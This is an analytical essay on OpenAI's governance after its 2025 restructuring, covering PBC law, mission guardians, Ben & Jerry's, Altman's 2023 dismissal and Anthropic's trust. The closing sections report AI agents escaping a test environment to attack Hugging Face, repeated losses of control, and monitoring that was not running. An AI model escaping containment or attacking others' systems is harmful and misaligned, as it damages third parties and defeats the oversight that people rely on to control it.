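Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, doubts that AI startups need a special legal form. The business judgment rule already protects directors who care about safety. Investors can promise in advance not to sue over certain decisions, and venture capitalists rarely sue founders anyway, because a reputation for doing so would lose them future deals. A company that wants someone to police its mission can give that person a veto in its charter or by contract. Section 122(18), a recent addition to Delaware law, expressly allows contracts that require a stockholder's consent before the company acts. Weiss thinks PBC status adds only very soft constraints on directors. It may also put off some investors, who look at dozens of companies for each investment and can easily pass over an unusual one.

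These substitutes are weakest in the situations where a PBC's rules would help most. A promise not to sue must be narrow and reasonable, and Weiss acknowledges that it would not protect directors who deliberately sacrificed stockholders' money for safety. A safety veto may also be open to challenge if an ordinary corporation's directors breached their duty by granting it. Weiss cites two Forum posts from 2024, one by Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock on how section 122(18) fits with directors' duties, and one by Jim An on whether a court would compel a company to honor such a contract. A PBC's directors could defend the veto more easily because their duties already include the public benefit.

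The argument about reputation depends on a small group of investors who expect to deal with one another again, so it would be much weaker once anyone could buy OpenAI's shares. The disadvantage to startups also matters little in OpenAI's case, since Weiss accepts that investors will overlook unusual terms to get into an exceptional company.

Weiss is also skeptical of the profit cap that OpenAI gave up, because a cap can give investors a reason to oppose a safety feature that benefits both the company and the public. In a simplified example, two investors each own half of a startup worth $100 million. A safety feature has an even chance of raising its value to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million, so on average the company gains $5 million and an uncapped investor gains $2.5 million. An investor whose payout is capped at $50 million gains nothing in the good case and loses $5 million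 in the bad one, so on average the feature costs that investor $2.5 million.

The cap has this effect only if it is close to what the investor expects to receive. A cap of $500 million would change nothing in this example, and OpenAI's original cap of 100 times the investment was also far above expected returns when the company set it. Weiss's example covers only the investors' incentives. The cap was also meant to send extreme profits to the nonprofit, and PBC law has no equivalent.

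### A form used in reverse

Goldblatt, in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, argues that OpenAI used the PBC form for the reverse of its intended purpose. Delaware designed the form for businesses that start from profit and add a public purpose, and it protects directors who sacrifice profit for that purpose. OpenAI started from a mission and adopted the form to make profit legitimate, so the same protection now covers directors who depart from the mission for profit. Goldblatt adds that excusing directors from damages shields the decisions that a company with a mission most needs to police. He also argues that once profit is a legitimate aim alongside a mission as diffuse as OpenAI's, there is no benchmark for judging how directors balance the two.

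This argument is persuasive for prices, advertising and lobbying, where OpenAI now has permission, but no longer a duty, to put the mission first. It is less persuasive for safety, because Section 365(b) protects decisions that involve the balancing duty, and OpenAI's charter excludes safety and security from that balancing. A court could also order directors to stop even if they are excused from damages.

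Defenders of public benefit corporations can reply that the form frees directors to put the mission first. That helps an ordinary company that converts, but OpenAI's directors were already free to put the mission first, and were obliged to. The October 2025 restructuring removed most of that obligation while leaving them free to do so. They could have lost much of that freedom too if OpenAI had become an ordinary corporation.

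That freedom also answers part of Not for Private Gain's case against relying on the nonprofit's control. The group argued in May 2025 that directors chosen by the nonprofit would have the same balancing duty as directors chosen by investors. They might feel bound to favor profit, and if the nonprofit dismissed them, so might their replacements. But the statute rarely requires directors to favor profit. The Foundation can appoint people who will usually favor the mission, and the law will protect them when they do.

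Fan and Nguyen propose requiring AI startups by law to have a safety committee on their boards, a check that OpenAI accepted by agreement. Goldblatt expects even a stricter PBC law to miss the largest risks, including executives who act without consulting the board and steady commercial pressure that never produces a formal decision for a committee to review.

Goldblatt's main evidence is a confrontation in February 2026 between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. Anthropic resisted the government's demands at great commercial risk, while OpenAI, which had the more elaborate structure, did not visibly resist. Goldblatt attributes the difference to their leaders' conviction. A single episode is weak evidence for that, and OpenAI may have objected in private. But both companies are Delaware PBCs, so their legal form cannot explain the difference.

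## Will the people guarding OpenAI's mission do too little or too much?

On most matters the law leaves OpenAI's directors free to favor either the mission or profit, so much depends on who they are and how they use their power. Most critics expect them to yield to commercial pressure. In their Forum post of 11 May 2026, Fried and Reiter agree that this could happen, but warn that the directors could instead act boldly and damage both the investors and the mission.

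### What a mission guardian is

Fried and Reiter use "self-appointed mission guardians" to mean people who can override a company's investors for the sake of a social mission, and whom the investors did not choose. Guardians typically pick their own successors. Companies install them because they believe directors chosen by investors will not look after society's interests.

The usual criticism of guardians is that they do too little. A for-profit company can pay its directors in shares, but nobody can design a bonus that pays out when humanity benefits. Guardians therefore gain nothing by defending the mission, while investors, business partners, founders and employees with equity press them to give way.

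Fried and Reiter reply that guardians who have no incentives and answer to nobody may just as easily do too much. They think the arrangement fails when guardians hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians wanted, which they call "double trouble". They don't count harm to investors alone as a failure, since guardians are there to override investors. They call the chance of double trouble "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the first company where it happened.

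In the full paper, Fried and Reiter find only three companies with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out Patagonia and Bosch, which have mission-minded controllers but no outside investors. They also leave out Hershey, because the trust that controls it relies on the company's dividends to run a school, so its interests are much the same as other stockholders'.

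### Ben & Jerry's

Unilever, the consumer-goods group, bought the ice-cream maker in 2000. To win the deal, it agreed to a board of eleven directors, nine of whom would choose their own successors. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. The nine independent directors were primarily responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand.

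For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. The directors say they saved a Vermont factory that the chief executive wanted to close in 2008. In July 2021, the directors announced against Unilever's wishes that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. They objected to sales in the territories that Israel captured in 1967. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law did not allow Zinger to stop selling there while still selling in Israel.

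At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the rights to run the business in Israel and the territories for as long as he wished. The directors' attempt to end the sales had made them permanent. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands. The new parent company imposed term limits that forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues, and the other independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. Mittal and the others are challenging the changes in court.

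The damage to the mission, as the directors saw it, is plain, but the damage to investors is less certain than the Forum post suggests. In the post, Fried and Reiter write that Unilever's chief executive resigned and that its shares fell by billions of dollars, more than the whole ice-cream business had ever been worth. In their paper, they put the loss at almost $10 billion, from a value of about $150 billion, but add that Unilever had released disappointing results around the same time. The headline of the news article they cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. The chief executive announced his retirement fourteen months after the boycott. By then he had also made a failed bid for part of the drugmaker GSK, and an activist investor had joined the board.

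### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, whose six members included Altman, dismissed him as chief executive and director, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Press reports pointed to worries that he was commercializing products too fast, and the board had learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One of them answered that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". This was a defensible view of the law for directors of a charity, but their bargaining position was weak because the staff could leave.

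Three days after the dismissal, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had taken part in the dismissal, and Mira Murati, whom the board had first named interim chief executive. On 22 November the board gave in. Of the directors who had opposed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Sutskever and Murati, reportedly among the more safety-minded people at the company, later left to found competitors.

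Fried and Reiter conclude that the guardians nearly wiped out the investors and may well have made OpenAI less safe. The investors avoided that loss and kept their stakes in a company worth about $500 billion two years later. The claim about safety depends on what would have happened if the board had not fired Altman. Fried and Reiter also concede that the directors may have had other reasons for firing him, and perhaps "just did not like him".

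### Overreach or defeat?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published by the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same week. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to abandon their social commitments under market pressure. A small stockholder whose vote won't decide a takeover has little reason not to sell to a bidder who would make the company more profitable but less scrupulous. Directors who want to keep their jobs therefore adopt the bidder's methods before a bidder can take over.

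According to the chapter, OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. They weakened their stockholders but gave a share of future profits to "superstakeholders", the chapter's term for employees they could not replace and technology companies whose resources they needed. Microsoft and OpenAI's staff brought Altman back without having a vote on the nonprofit's board.

This reading explains the backfire better. In both of Fried and Reiter's cases, the guardians failed at their mission because somebody stronger overruled them. If Ben & Jerry's directors had been able to override Unilever, the sales in Israel would have ended, and if OpenAI's board had been able to withstand its staff, Altman would have stayed fired. A defender of the paper could answer that guardians who misjudge their own strength still do damage, and a footnote in it suggests that Ben & Jerry's directors may have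 done so. But taking power away from such guardians mainly protects investors, and it would not have helped either board achieve its mission.

Two failures among three companies are also too few to establish a failure rate, and public disasters are much easier to find than quiet successes such as the Vermont factory. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may work well elsewhere, even indefinitely. They make no claim about whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI, but they doubt that guardians at one or two companies achieve much, because competitors without guardians will take up the projects those companies abandon.

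### Why the restructuring changed so little

The 2025 restructuring left the same kind of people in charge, since the Foundation's directors still choose their own successors and control the company. Fried and Reiter expect the Safety and Security Committee's veto to apply broadly, because most AI projects raise some question of safety or security. Investors cannot end this arrangement, which OpenAI inherited from its origins as a charity rather than deliberately chose.

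Even so, Fried and Reiter doubt that the events of 2023 will repeat soon. The new directors presumably got their seats because people expected them to behave differently. Other companies have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would do less good, and its engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. The directors decide how the Foundation spends its share of the profits, which gives them a reason to want more. All of these are also reasons to expect the directors to do too little. So for the next few years, Fried and Reiter's forecast is close to that of the critics they set out to correct. They differ from the critics about the long run, when different directors in changed circumstances might surprise everyone, as Ben & Jerry's did after two decades.

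### Anthropic's kill switch

Fried and Reiter think Anthropic is much safer for investors. Its guardians are the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which differs from the OpenAI Foundation in these ways:

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors it chooses | All | Four of seven |
| Vetoes | The company's mission, major deals, and actions on safety and security | Only changes that would weaken its own right to choose directors |
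| Financial stake | 26% and a warrant | Almost none |
| What it must pursue | The mission alone | The mission, stockholders' returns and the interests of others affected |
| Can investors end its power? | No | Yes, by a supermajority |

Some decisions at Anthropic also need the vote of either one particular investor-chosen director or 61% of the board. Four of the seven directors are only 57%, so the trust's appointees cannot approve these decisions alone.

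The most important difference is that the supermajority can rewrite the trust without the trustees' consent. In their Forum post of October 2023, Morley and colleagues, who were Anthropic's outside counsel, call this power "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders. They say the required majority grows over time, as experience accumulates and the technology becomes more powerful, but they do not give its size. Anthropic's seven founders each own slightly less than 2% of the company, or roughly 13% together. If votes follow shares, they could block a rewrite by themselves only if the required majority were above about 87%.

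Fried and Reiter, who call the same power a "kill switch", acknowledge that it makes the trustees more likely to do too little. They expect investors not to use it when humanity is really at risk, partly because they would fear public criticism. That assumes investors and trustees will agree about when the risk is real, but a company most needs guardians when they disagree. Only the company and large, long-standing stockholders can sue to enforce the trust. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that these stockholders might sue trustees who hurt the company but presumably not trustees who permit something unsafe and profitable.

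Anthropic has had no public crisis of this kind, but its trust dates only from 2023, and Ben & Jerry's went twenty years without such a crisis.

### The Safety and Security Committee at work

The committee's four members in November 2025 were Zico Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped write Not For Private Gain's response to the restructuring, said that month in 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *OpenAI* that they might be quite a good team. He added that leaving the job to four volunteer directors without staff would be "a big failure mode".

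Ten months later, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away money. The Foundation still had no chief executive. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, dated from April 2025 and did not mention the committee's power to stop a release.

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from its chair, Kolter. He testified at the Musk trial that it had formally requested a delay "two times", that its requests for information had held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. This is some evidence against the fears that the committee will do too little or too much, since it acted and the company did not collapse. However, OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee asked for the delays, and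 management may have agreed readily only because they did the company little harm. The committee has not yet faced a public dispute like the one in 2023, with most of the staff on the other side.

### One board or two?

When OpenAI restructured, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. In July 2026 David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards, bringing the overlap to nine of ten. Each runs a company that Not For Private Gain describes as a significant OpenAI customer. On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its own board only, leaving nine of its eleven directors on both boards. Christiano had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust.

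Fried and Reiter worry that the overlap lets the guardians run the business directly, with nobody in between to restrain them. Critics of OpenAI have the opposite worry, that the company's directors are supposed to supervise themselves. OpenAI says shared directors avoid "fragmented governance" and let the mission and commercial success advance together. The directors have the same legal duty in both roles on safety, so the conflict there comes more from habit and loyalty than from law, but their duties in the two roles differ on everything else.

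A year after the agreements, critics published *OpenAI Report Card*, which credits the company with meeting the minimum requirements of nonprofit control but not their intent. Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the deadline, and the critics suspect it was a public relations move. They also list business ties, drawing partly on documents from the Musk trial. About two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Greg Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes. D'Angelo's stake matters most here because he sits on the safety committee.

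The *OpenAI Report Card* is less convincing on safety. Its summary says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but its details spread those closures over roughly two years, so they began before the restructuring. It also accuses OpenAI of dropping safety from the nonprofit's mission during the restructuring, but the nonprofit's 2020 legal purpose, which 80,000 Hours quotes, already mentioned safe development only as something the nonprofit might also support.

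### After the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The committee's power to halt releases was little help because the harm came from testing, but the committee also reviews OpenAI's safety practices while models are in development. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack. In September, according to Not For Private Gain, the public still did not know whether the committee had heard about earlier escapes or what it had done in response to this one.

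Both states that had let the restructuring proceed later opened investigations into OpenAI. Duball reported on 2 October, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena. A month later, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware had served one too. A year earlier, the Delaware Department of Justice had announced that it had secured "action on safety" from OpenAI. A subpoena demands evidence and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

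California went further in November and sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable, that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety and misled the public about its safeguards, and that it then obstructed the investigation. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

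OpenAI had responded to the attack before California sued. It called the episode a "warning shot" and acknowledged that software meant to monitor its models' reasoning had not been running on the tests involved. Not For Private Gain reports that in August OpenAI promised new safeguards and slower training while it updated the Preparedness Framework. The company also urged California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits.

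The first page of the California Attorney General's complaint cites statutes on unfair business practices and public nuisance, so the state can win without proving that the Foundation neglected its charitable purpose. But if the state proves that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper oversight, the finding will support the charge that the guardians did too little, because the committee was responsible for reviewing those practices. In May, Fried and Reiter suggested that the attorneys general might lack the will, means or political clout to police the Foundation, but Bonta, at least, has since shown the will to take it to court.
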